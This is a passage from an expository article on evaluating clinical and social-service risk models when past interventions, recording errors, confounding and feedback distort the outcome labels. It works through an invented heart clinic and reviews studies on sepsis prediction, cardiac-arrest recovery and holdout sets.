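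The clinic's own data can sometimes narrow the ranges. If all untreated patients have the same error rates, every recorded risk lies between α₀ and 1 − β₀. If the recorded risks of the clinic's untreated patients run from 0.05 to 0.60, then α₀ is at most 0.05 and β₀ at most 0.40, and the untreated risk of a typical patient lies between 0.22 and 0.36. Unlike a minimum or maximum anchor, this method does not require any patient to have a true risk of 0 or 1.

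That step fails if error rates vary from patient to patient. The lowest recorded risk then limits the false positive rate only for the patient who has that risk, so the clinic is left with its original ranges.

Such variation can also change how patients rank by risk. Take two untreated patients with recorded risks of 0.16 and 0.215. If each patient can have any rates within the original ranges, the first patient's true risk could be anywhere from 0.086 to 0.32 and the second's from 0.164 to 0.43, so either could be at higher risk. The clinic could limit this problem by setting separate, narrower ranges for groups it understands better, such as patients who see a doctor every month.

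### Hidden confounding

Random enrolment protected the clinic from hidden confounding, but most developers have to use data from decisions that people made for their own reasons. Guerdan and colleagues think that assuming no hidden confounding is probably the strictest of their method's causal assumptions.

Suppose doctors had chosen which half of the clinic's patients to enrol in the programme, and the clinic has already corrected the errors in its records. Of the patients who were not enrolled, 30% had a heart attack. The clinic wants to know what the risk would be across all its patients without the programme, but nobody saw what would have happened to the enrolled patients without it.

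Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, handle this by limiting how different the unseen outcomes can be. For people with the same recorded characteristics, let δ be the risk under an option among those who did not receive it, minus the risk among those who did. Then

risk under the option = risk among those who received it + share who did not receive it × δ.

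If there is no hidden confounding, δ is 0 and the risk for all the clinic's patients without the programme is 0.30. With no assumption at all, anywhere from none to all of the enrolled patients might have had a heart attack without the programme, so the risk for all patients lies between 0.15 and 0.65. Most developers will want an assumption between these two extremes. For example, the clinic might judge that the enrolled patients' untreated risk was between 1 and 1.5 times that of the other patients. The enrolled patients' untreated risk would then be between 0.30 and 0.45, and the risk for all patients between 0.30 and 0.375.

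Working out how much confounding would overturn a result can also help. In this example, 15% of enrolled patients and 30% of the others had a heart attack. The programme would have no effect if the enrolled patients had been half as likely as the others to have a heart attack, with or without the programme. Doctors who were trying to enrol the sickest patients are unlikely to have chosen such a healthy group.

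The multiplier of 1.5 is a judgement, and the clinic's data cannot confirm it. Other methods for this problem assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced past decisions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy point out that such limits may be hard to reason about when people made the decisions. A cardiologist may have a view on whether enrolled patients were twice as likely to have a heart attack, but probably not on how much an unnamed factor changed their odds of enrolment.

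Data can sometimes replace part of the judgement. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a mortgage, but it may see whether they defaulted on a credit card. The developer can assume that the two outcomes agree equally often for approved and refused applicants. Suppose they agree for 90% of approved applicants, and 5% of refused applicants default on a card. Under that assumption, between 5% and 15% of refused applicants would have defaulted on a mortgage.

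The paper also mentions medical spending as a possible proxy for health. The assumption is more doubtful in that case because the errors in the health-cost audit data differed so much between enrolled and unenrolled patients.

Chance variation in who makes the decision also provides information. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 18% of all this judge's defendants are released and then miss a court date. We don't know how the detained 10% would have behaved, so between 18% and 28% of this judge's defendants would miss court if all were released. Random assignment makes the judges' defendants alike, so the same range applies to the defendants of a strict judge who releases only half. This works only if the choice of judge does not affect whether a released defendant comes to court.

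Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy applied their methods to loan data from a large Australian financial institution. Both the predicted risk of default and comparisons of the model's fairness between income groups varied substantially with the assumptions about hidden confounding. A lender that reported only the results for δ = 0 would therefore have given a false impression of certainty.

Their framework assumes the outcome is recorded correctly for people who received the option. A clinic with both problems has to combine the two ranges. If the true risk for untreated patients is between 0.164 and 0.43, and enrolled patients' risk without treatment would be 1 to 1.5 times as high, then the risk without treatment across all patients is between 0.164 and 0.54.

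### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Like the sepsis labels described earlier, some records contain no information about people under one option. If a database counts everyone without a laboratory test as healthy, then α = 0 and β = 1 for untested patients. Their recorded risk is always 0, and the correction becomes

(0 − 0) / (1 − 0 − 1) = 0 / 0.

Any true risk from 0 to 1 fits the data.

The developer can still learn something from the tested patients, because a test does not change whether someone is already ill. If there is no hidden confounding, a model trained only on tested patients estimates the right risk, but it may be inaccurate for the kinds of patients doctors seldom test.

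Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that also uses the untested patients:

1. Train a risk model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of getting a test.
3. Keep the test results as labels for tested patients. Give each untested patient the risk model's current estimate, a number between 0 and 1, as a temporary label or "pseudo-label".
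4. Retrain the risk model on everyone, update the pseudo-labels, and repeat until the estimates settle.

The retraining step adds a second term to the usual loss. This term compares the recorded label with the estimated risk multiplied by the chance of a test, because a patient has a positive record only if they are both ill and tested. For untested patients, the term pushes the estimated risk down, more strongly where tests are common. Chang and Wiens designed it for situations where doctors test one group, such as men, more readily than another, so that a model trained on the raw record would underestimate illness in the group with fewer tests.

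The method assumes that tests are accurate and that no hidden factor affects both illness and testing. It also assumes that group membership can influence who gets a test but has no effect on illness once the model accounts for the other characteristics. This last assumption would be wrong for a disease that is more common in men for reasons missing from the data. The method also provides no information about patients who have no chance of a test.

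In the main simulation, doctors tested 25% of people, and members of one group were twice as likely to get a test as members of the other. Chang and Wiens measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen healthy one. A guess scores 0.5. They repeated the simulation with different relationships between characteristics and illness, and the median AUC was:

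- 0.657 for a model trained on the raw record
- 0.787 for the pseudo-label method
- 0.815 for a model trained only on tested people

Discarding untested people gave the best ranking of patients in a typical run. The pseudo-label method was more dependable. Its worst result was 0.768, compared with 0.623 when untested people were discarded, and its accuracy differed less between the two groups. When doctors tested many more people, training only on tested people was good enough. When they tested very few, every method left large differences between the groups.

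The researchers also used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true and hid some of them, using simulated rules for whom to test. The pseudo-label method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best competing method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the diagnoses. None of these models predicted sepsis well, so the result is stronger evidence about recovering lost labels than about clinical use. The simulated rules also used known symptoms, so neither experiment tested what happens when doctors act on information that is missing from the data.

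The method is suitable for ranking patients but not for estimating their risk. Its loss counts each positive test twice, which Chang and Wiens accept because they care about ranking. If patients of one kind have a true risk of 0.30 and doctors test half of them, the formula implies that a flexible model would estimate their risk at about 0.41. A clinic that wanted to compare risks with and without treatment would do better with the model trained on tested patients.

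None of this helps if the option that leaves the record blank also changes the outcome. That doesn't happen when doctors skip a test, which leaves the patient as ill as before, but it does happen when they withdraw life support and the patient dies.

### When stopping treatment hides the outcome

Many people resuscitated after their hearts stop are in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. They need to know the patient's chance of recovery if care continues. When doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies. The death is recorded correctly, but nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered with continued care, which is the target outcome.

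*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 2,497 such patients from one American hospital. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. It was indeterminate for the other 1,429, of whom 867 had life support withdrawn by doctors and 562 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Without further assumptions, the share of all 2,497 who would have recovered with continued care could be anything from 29% to 86%.

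Developers can deal with this gap by leaving out the indeterminate patients, assuming that none would have recovered, copying the outcomes of similar patients, or asking experts. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten such approaches on an overlapping group of patients. All ten models had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93 on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions differed sharply for patients from whom doctors had withdrawn care. For 19.6% of those patients, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. Doctors often use 1% as a threshold when they discuss withdrawing care.

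Recalibrating the models would not remove the disagreement, because they also ranked patients differently. One patient's predicted chance of recovery was above 70% in one model and below 5% in another. The researchers also could not use known outcomes to choose between the models, because all ten predicted those outcomes about equally well.

Shen and colleagues used expert judgements as labels for the indeterminate patients. Three to five experts had rated each patient on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The researchers converted these ratings to probabilities and averaged them for each patient. They trained a neural network on the known outcomes, with an added penalty equal to the squared difference between its predictions and the experts' averages. They could bring the predictions closer to the experts' averages by increasing the weight of this penalty, or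 let them differ more by reducing it. They could also give more weight to patients known to have had a poor outcome.

The table shows how five models did. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The last column is the average distance between a model's predictions and the experts' averages.

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, indeterminate outcomes |
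|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Decision trees, expert averages added | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUC barely changes, so a developer who looked only at rankings among patients with known outcomes would think the three networks equally good. But the closer a network comes to the experts, the less accurate its probabilities become for those patients. Their recovery rate is 68%, and forecasting 68% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.218, slightly better than that of the network with a moderate pull. The network with a strong pull does worse than a forecast of 50% for everyone, which would score 0.25.

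Part of this comes from the training settings. The network with the strongest pull also counted each known poor outcome 32 times, which lowers the chance of recovery it predicts for everyone. Its predictions came close to the experts' partly because it gave nearly all patients a low chance of recovery, including many for whom every expert had estimated a chance above 1%.

The models also had less information than the experts. They used a short list of early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, while the experts saw brain scans and recordings of brain activity. If two patients match on that list but a scan shows severe brain damage in only one, a model must give both the same prediction, which will be too low for one or too high for the other. Shen and colleagues kept the list short on purpose, and the trade-off might be milder for a model with better inputs.

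The experts may still be wrong, but for the same reason they are probably closer to the truth than the models trained only on known outcomes, which gave the indeterminate patients much higher chances of recovery.

### Whether the experts share the doctors' beliefs

One objection is that the experts may share the beliefs that led doctors to withdraw care. If doctors always withdraw life support from patients with a certain sign of brain damage, nobody sees such a patient recover, and each death seems to confirm that the sign rules out recovery. Experts trained in that system could repeat its mistakes, and a model that learned from them would make the same mistakes with new patients.

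Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) collected the ratings for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. They recruited 38 specialists from several countries. Small groups of them reviewed each case by video and could ask questions. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive "if life-sustaining therapies had been continued".

Some details of the study support the objection. The experts knew that the patients had died, which could have made a poor outcome seem more inevitable. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients also gave lower estimates than experts from elsewhere. This would fit with local habits shaping judgement, but the hospital's own experts may also have known more about the care these patients received.

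The results also show that the panel did not simply endorse what had happened. In 63.8% of the 1,431 cases, at least one expert thought the patient had a 1% or greater chance of recovery. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because each case had three or four experts and only one had to think so. But in 15.9% of cases, every expert put the chance at 1% or more. Some of these patients had died of organ failure without a decision to withdraw care, so not all of these cases contradict a doctor's judgement.

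The objection is strongest for the 518 patients whom every expert gave a chance below 1%. The experts' agreement could come from shared training as easily as from shared insight, so it supports their judgement less than agreement normally would. Elmer and colleagues partly checked that judgement by mixing in 30 patients who had recovered and hiding their outcomes from the experts. This check can reveal excessive pessimism about patients whom doctors kept treating, but not about the kinds of patients whom doctors never keep treating.

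Better evidence could come from places where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing life support. Even there, doctors who expect a patient to die may treat them less intensively, as Elmer and colleagues note.

Shen and colleagues accept that the experts may be wrong and describe a close match as agreement with expert belief, not as accuracy, which is the right way to read the last column of their table. Nobody can use these data to find the best point on the trade-off, because a model that agrees more closely with the experts may be either more or less accurate.

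Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report how they constructed such labels and compare the predictions that other reasonable choices would have produced. A doctor who sees that a patient's estimated chance ranges from under 1% to over 10%, depending on the method, knows not to rely on any one estimate. The researchers also suggest predicting something observable, such as whether experts agreed about similar patients. In Elmer and colleagues' study, the experts' estimates fell on opposite sides of the 1% threshold in 48% of cases.

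## Testing the model before and after it is put to use

Developers usually test a model by training it on some of the records and comparing its predictions with the outcomes recorded in the rest. This shows how well the model predicts what staff will record if they keep making decisions as before, but not whether it gives the right risk under either option.

In the invented clinic, where a random half of the patients were in the programme, 26% of typical patients in the held-out records would have a recorded heart attack. The naive model predicts 26%, so it would pass the test. A model that gave the correct untreated risk of 30% would seem to overestimate the risk. It would look even worse if tested only on untreated patients, whose recorded rate is 21.5%.

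### Measuring accuracy under one option

Coston and colleagues redefine the usual measures of accuracy in terms of what would happen without the intervention. Recall becomes the share of people the model flags among those who would have the event without the intervention. Precision becomes the share of flagged people who would have the event without the intervention. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives an untreated risk of about 30% would have the event without the intervention.

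Nobody can observe how people who got the intervention would have fared without it. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, 1,000 of each kind, 800 of the first kind and 200 of the second went untreated. If their untreated risks of a heart attack are 20% and 40% and the records are accurate, the untreated patients have 160 + 80 = 240 heart attacks, or 24%, but the untreated risk across all 2,000 patients is 30%.

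As in training, weights can correct this. The developer divides each untreated patient's outcome by the chance that such a patient went untreated:

160 / 0.8 + 80 / 0.2 = 600 heart attacks among 2,000 patients, or 30%.

The answer depends on the propensities, though. If the clinic wrongly believed that every patient had a 50% chance of enrolment, it would get 24% again. Coston and colleagues therefore prefer a doubly robust estimate, which also uses a model of the untreated outcome. Each person contributes

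prediction + (1 − T) / (1 − propensity) × (Y − prediction).

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 25% for the higher-risk patients. The predictions then add up to 200 + 250 = 450 heart attacks. But the 200 untreated higher-risk patients had 80 heart attacks, and the model predicted 50. Dividing the extra 30 by 0.2 adds 150, which brings the total back to the correct 600. If the predictions were right and the propensities wrong, the errors would average zero however they were weighted. The estimate is therefore right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. To calculate recall, the developer adds up these corrected values for the flagged patients and divides by the total for all patients.

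If the record has errors, the developer can replace Y in the formula with (Y − α₀) / (1 − α₀ − β₀), which equals the true outcome on average. But if the developer trains and tests the model with the same wrong error rates, its estimates will closely match the test results even though both are wrong. In the earlier example, the mistaken maximum anchor turned a recorded risk of 0.215 into an estimate of 0.353, and it would change the test result to 0.353 too. Checking a fresh sample of records would reveal the mistake.

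In experiments published in 2020, Coston and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 artificial cases whose outcomes they knew both with and without treatment. Treatment cut the risk by 90%, and past decision-makers had given it to 40% of one group and 71% of another. A model trained on everybody did better on the ordinary test, but a model trained only on untreated people did better when checked against the true untreated outcomes. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the results of that check. The experiment was an easy test of the method, because the models of both the outcome and the propensity had the right mathematical form.

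They then used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline, with a new call within six months as the outcome. The model trained on all calls again scored better on the ordinary test. The two models scored about the same when tested on screened-out calls alone, and the model trained on screened-out calls scored better on the doubly robust test.

Nobody knows which test was right about these families, so Coston and colleagues looked at what social workers later decided. If staff screened in the half of calls with the highest scores, the model trained on screened-out calls would identify 73% of the cases that ended in foster placement, and the other model about 50%. For predicting placement, the first model had an AUC of 0.62 and the other had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

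This is reasonable evidence for the method, but the doubly robust test used predictions from one of the two models it was comparing, which could favour that model if the estimated propensities were wrong. Also, new calls and placements are both proxies for harm.

Ordinary tests can also mislead about fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where only boys get tutoring, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and everyone who is tutored passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms for boys.

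### What happens once staff act on the scores

Before release, a developer can run the model and store its scores without showing them to anyone. The model can affect outcomes only once staff see its scores, so outcomes from this period are free of its influence.

Suppose the corrected model estimates the typical patient's untreated risk at 30%, and the clinic enrols such patients in the programme because of that estimate. The programme halves their risk, but their recorded rate is 30.5%. That almost matches the forecast, so the clinic will probably conclude that the model is excellent and the programme useless.

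With an accurate record, the clinic would see a rate of 15%. Because the programme had worked, the same model would seem to overestimate risk by a factor of two, and the clinic might withdraw it.

In their review *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call a forecast "self-negating" if it prompts people to prevent the predicted event. For example, a hospital might give extra follow-up to patients who are predicted to be readmitted. The clinic's forecasts are self-negating whichever way it keeps its records, but this can be seen only in the accurate record.

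This makes routine monitoring hard to interpret. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians' responses to predictions change the labels that hospitals use to evaluate the model, and turns to causal inference for a solution. But the weighting methods described earlier cannot help a clinic that enrols everyone above a cut-off, because the clinic has no untreated high-risk patients to weight.

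Tracking an earlier outcome may not help either. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival, as an early warning. That is sensible for deaths, because hospitals record them whatever treatment the patient had. But if the clinic tracked abnormal blood tests as an early sign of heart attacks, the programme's extra testing would distort the warning too.

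### Retraining on the results

Many developers respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining on recent records. If the record were accurate and the cut-off were 25%, the clinic would first enrol its typical patients, whose risk is 30%. The retrained model would predict a risk of 15% for them, because enrolment had lowered it, and the clinic would leave them out. Their risk would then return to 30%, the next model would predict that, and the clinic would enrol them again.

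Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that this can happen much more generally. They assume that staff intervene more as the score rises. Repeated retraining then makes the scores swing between two values if the interventions change risk enough, and lets them settle if the change is small. They compare the problem to a health service that vaccinates widely against influenza, sees few cases and concludes that nobody needs the vaccine. They also show that a better training procedure can produce a model that performs worse in use, so an organisation might reject a real improvement.

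A risk score can still be wrong after it settles. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone with a risk of 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score could settle at 30%, and the patient would get milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for.

These analyses assume the recorded outcome is correct. Retraining on the clinic's distorted record gives the typical patient a risk of 30.5%, so the score barely changes and the patient stays enrolled. But enrolment can perpetuate itself. Suppose some patients have a risk of 15% without the programme and 7.5% with it. If the clinic has enrolled them, their recorded risk is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.075 = 25.25%, just above the cut-off, so they keep their places. If it has not, their recorded risk is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 13.25%,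 and they stay out. Two otherwise identical groups can therefore get very different scores for years because the clinic enrolled only one of them at the start.

Much of the theory of such feedback is about finding a "stable" model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and gives the example of US school districts that predict which pupils will graduate so that they can help the rest. The districts want their predictions to change the outcome, and a stable model is not evidence that the pupils have benefited.

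### Harm that leaves accuracy intact

A model can also harm people while remaining accurate, even with perfect records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of the side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live for six months and reserves treatment for those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though it helps them most because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

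In a hypothetical example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When everyone got radiotherapy, the model had an AUC of 0.60. The new policy widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which raises the AUC to 0.71 and would make the model appear to the hospital to have improved.

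Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in eight cases.

| Earlier practice | Who gets treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | People at high risk of a bad outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Everybody treated | People at high risk of a bad outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody treated | People likely to have a good outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
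| Everybody treated | People likely to have a good outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table is useful mainly as a warning against treating a high AUC as success. It is based on the assumptions that the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic, that the mix of patients stays the same and that past doctors treated everybody or nobody.

The test also needs an accurate record. Suppose the clinic has equal numbers of patients with untreated risks of 30% and 10%, and that it used to treat nobody but now enrols the 30% group. The AUC measured against real heart attacks falls from 0.66 to 0.56, which the table correctly classes as a benefit. But the AUC measured against recorded diagnoses rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so the table would wrongly class the programme as harmful.

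Checking calibration shows more, but only whether something changed. In the radiotherapy example, 20% of patients with a 40% survival forecast now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no useful difference. Either doctors treat the same people as before, or they have changed treatment only for people on whom it has no effect. The proof does not apply when treatment distorts the recorded outcome. If the clinic confirmed its 30% forecast against verified outcomes before launch and then monitored only recorded diagnoses, it would see good calibration throughout, even though enrolment had halved the risk.

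### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also appear accurate because staff have already recognised the problem. The sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a health-records company, scores hospital patients every few minutes. Its first version used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had begun treatment.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested that version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

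| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than guessing. Some of the drop in its AUC occurred because early prediction is harder for any model. The AUC of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so usually had longer to reach a high score. This may be why the model's AUC fell below 0.5.

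A study of two emergency departments in 2023, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the first version's alerts gave doctors a median warning of 0 minutes. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the model helped patients. The model could help, since an alert might speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, but showing this would require comparing patients' outcomes.

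The second version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians acted. The AUC still depends heavily on the method of scoring. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for this version using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 counting every prediction separately.

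The four health systems were already showing staff the new alerts during the study. Since the sepsis label requires a culture and antibiotics, an alert could prompt staff to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy. They doubt the effect was large, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals began using the new version, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one.

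Neither point is fully reassuring. Alerts can change which patients get a test without changing how many do, as happened with heart scans in the Taiwanese trial of electrocardiogram alerts. And if the old alerts were already influencing orders, the labels could have been unreliable all along even though the rate of sepsis stayed steady.

### Randomising who sees the score

A better way to find out whether a model helps is to give it to randomly chosen staff and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other staff's patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of trial. Comparing outcomes before and after a launch gives weaker evidence, because other policies and general trends also change outcomes.

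Some trials instead randomise patients, so that the same doctor sees scores for some patients and not others. The doctor may then apply what they learn from the scores to all their patients. They also get fewer alerts than in normal use, and may tire of them less. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users change with experience.

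They split the overall effect of a tool into the effect of first seeing it and the effect of getting used to it. A tool might help at first and then do harm as doctors stop checking its advice. They also define the effect of taking the tool away, which would show whether doctors had lost skills. In their proposed trial, some doctors always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. A trial that gives each doctor the tool throughout or not at all can need fewer doctors to measure the overall effect, but it cannot measure the parts separately.

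Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, ask a more basic question, which is whether predictions alter outcomes at all. Their test assigns "high risk" or "low risk" by the toss of a coin and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the groups' outcome rates have a sum s and a difference d, the number of people needed in each group is about

3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²).

Suppose a "high risk" label in the clinic leads to enrolment and a "low risk" label does not. With true rates of 15% for enrolled patients and 30% for the others, the formula gives 60 patients per group. At that size the test has only about an even chance of detecting the effect, so the clinic would want roughly twice as many. With the recorded rates of 30.5% and 21.5%, the formula gives 183 per group, and the test would suggest that enrolment does harm. If the programme cut the risk from 30% to about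 2%, the recorded rates would be equal, and the test could not detect the effect with any number of patients.

Random labels are hard to justify if doctors will act on them, since some very ill patients would be labelled "low risk". Gower-Winter and Krempl propose testing with random labels before a model exists, and accept that this may be unethical or too expensive in some settings. Randomising access to a real score avoids giving anybody false information.

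Hospitals also update their models more often than they can run trials. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial to calculate upper and lower limits on the effect of a new model. Its main assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse result than an incorrect one. It also assumes that the prediction does not change the true label, which is reasonable for a model that reads X-rays for pneumonia the patient already has. That second assumption fails for the clinic, because its forecasts lead to care that prevents the heart attacks.

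### Keeping a group without scores

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a permanent version of the same idea for retraining. The organisation withholds the score for a random "holdout set" of people and trains each new model on them, because the old model has not influenced their outcomes.

Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so a model retrained on all women would underestimate those women's risk. Women in the holdout set would get the care that doctors gave before the score existed.

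People who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute. Most of them had low scores, and any with high scores may have gone untreated for a reason that also affects their risk.

A holdout set gives the risk under ordinary care, which may include some treatment. In the clinic, if patients can join the programme only through the score, everyone in the holdout set is untreated, so this risk is the same as the risk without treatment. If doctors also enrol patients on their own judgement, the developer still has to adjust for treatment.

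### Why the clinic also needs an audit

Random assignment makes the groups alike, but staff still record outcomes differently for each group. The table shows what the clinic would conclude about its programme from four kinds of test. In the third row, doctors choose the sicker half of the patients, whose untreated risk is 40%, and leave out the half with a risk of 20%.

| Test | Not enrolled | Enrolled | Apparent effect |
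|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast compared with later diagnoses | 30% (forecast) | 30.5% | Almost none |
| Random enrolment, recorded diagnoses | 21.5% | 30.5% | 9 points worse |
| Doctors choose, audited outcomes | 20% | 20% | None |
| Random enrolment, audited outcomes | 30% | 15% | 15 points better |

Only combining random enrolment with audited outcomes gives the right answer. Auditing just 120 or so randomly chosen patients in each group would be enough to give the clinic an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

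A trial that randomises the score has the same weakness if the score changes how many people get the intervention. The weakness matters less if staff intervene about equally often with and without the score, as they did in Grimon and Mills's trial in Colorado.

In the audit, cardiologists have to check both groups equally thoroughly. If they only reread existing notes, they will have more test results for enrolled patients and may find mild heart attacks only in that group. The clinic could instead invite the sampled patients from both groups for the same examination at the end of the study, without telling the cardiologists who was enrolled. The comparison may still be unfair if fewer of the patients outside the programme attend.

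### Whether it is right to withhold help

Withholding a score is less serious than withholding treatment, because doctors can still treat anyone they are worried about. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout set, because without one the score becomes inaccurate for the whole population, whereas a holdout set limits the harm to its members. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm grows at most in proportion to the population to the power of two thirds. A population eight times as large would have only about four times the total harm.

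This argument is based on total harm, regardless of who suffers it. Women in the holdout set have a higher risk of pre-eclampsia because doctors allocate aspirin less accurately without risk scores, and the benefit goes to women who receive scores later. Choosing the holdout set at random gives every woman the same chance of being in it, but does not compensate those who are chosen. The argument also depends on having no good alternative to a holdout set. If an organisation records who got treatment and why, and some high-risk people go untreated anyway, it may be able to estimate the untreated risk without one.

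The case for withholding a score is strongest when nobody knows whether it helps, or when it has become unreliable. It is much weaker when a score is known to identify people who need a proven treatment for a serious condition. In that case, the organisation could randomise only people close to the cut-off, where doctors are least sure what to do, but it would learn little about people at much higher risk.

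A shortage of places can remove most of the difficulty of assigning them at random. If the clinic has 100 places and 300 equally eligible patients, a lottery leaves out no more people than any other method would. A child protection agency has less freedom, since it cannot leave a child in obvious danger for the sake of a comparison. But it can randomise whether staff see a score and still let them investigate any family.

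An audit does not withhold care from patients, but if the examination finds an untreated heart condition, the clinic has to offer treatment, and the study can no longer observe what happens to that patient without it. Examining patients only at the end of the study protects the comparison but delays treatment for anyone whose illness an earlier examination would have found.
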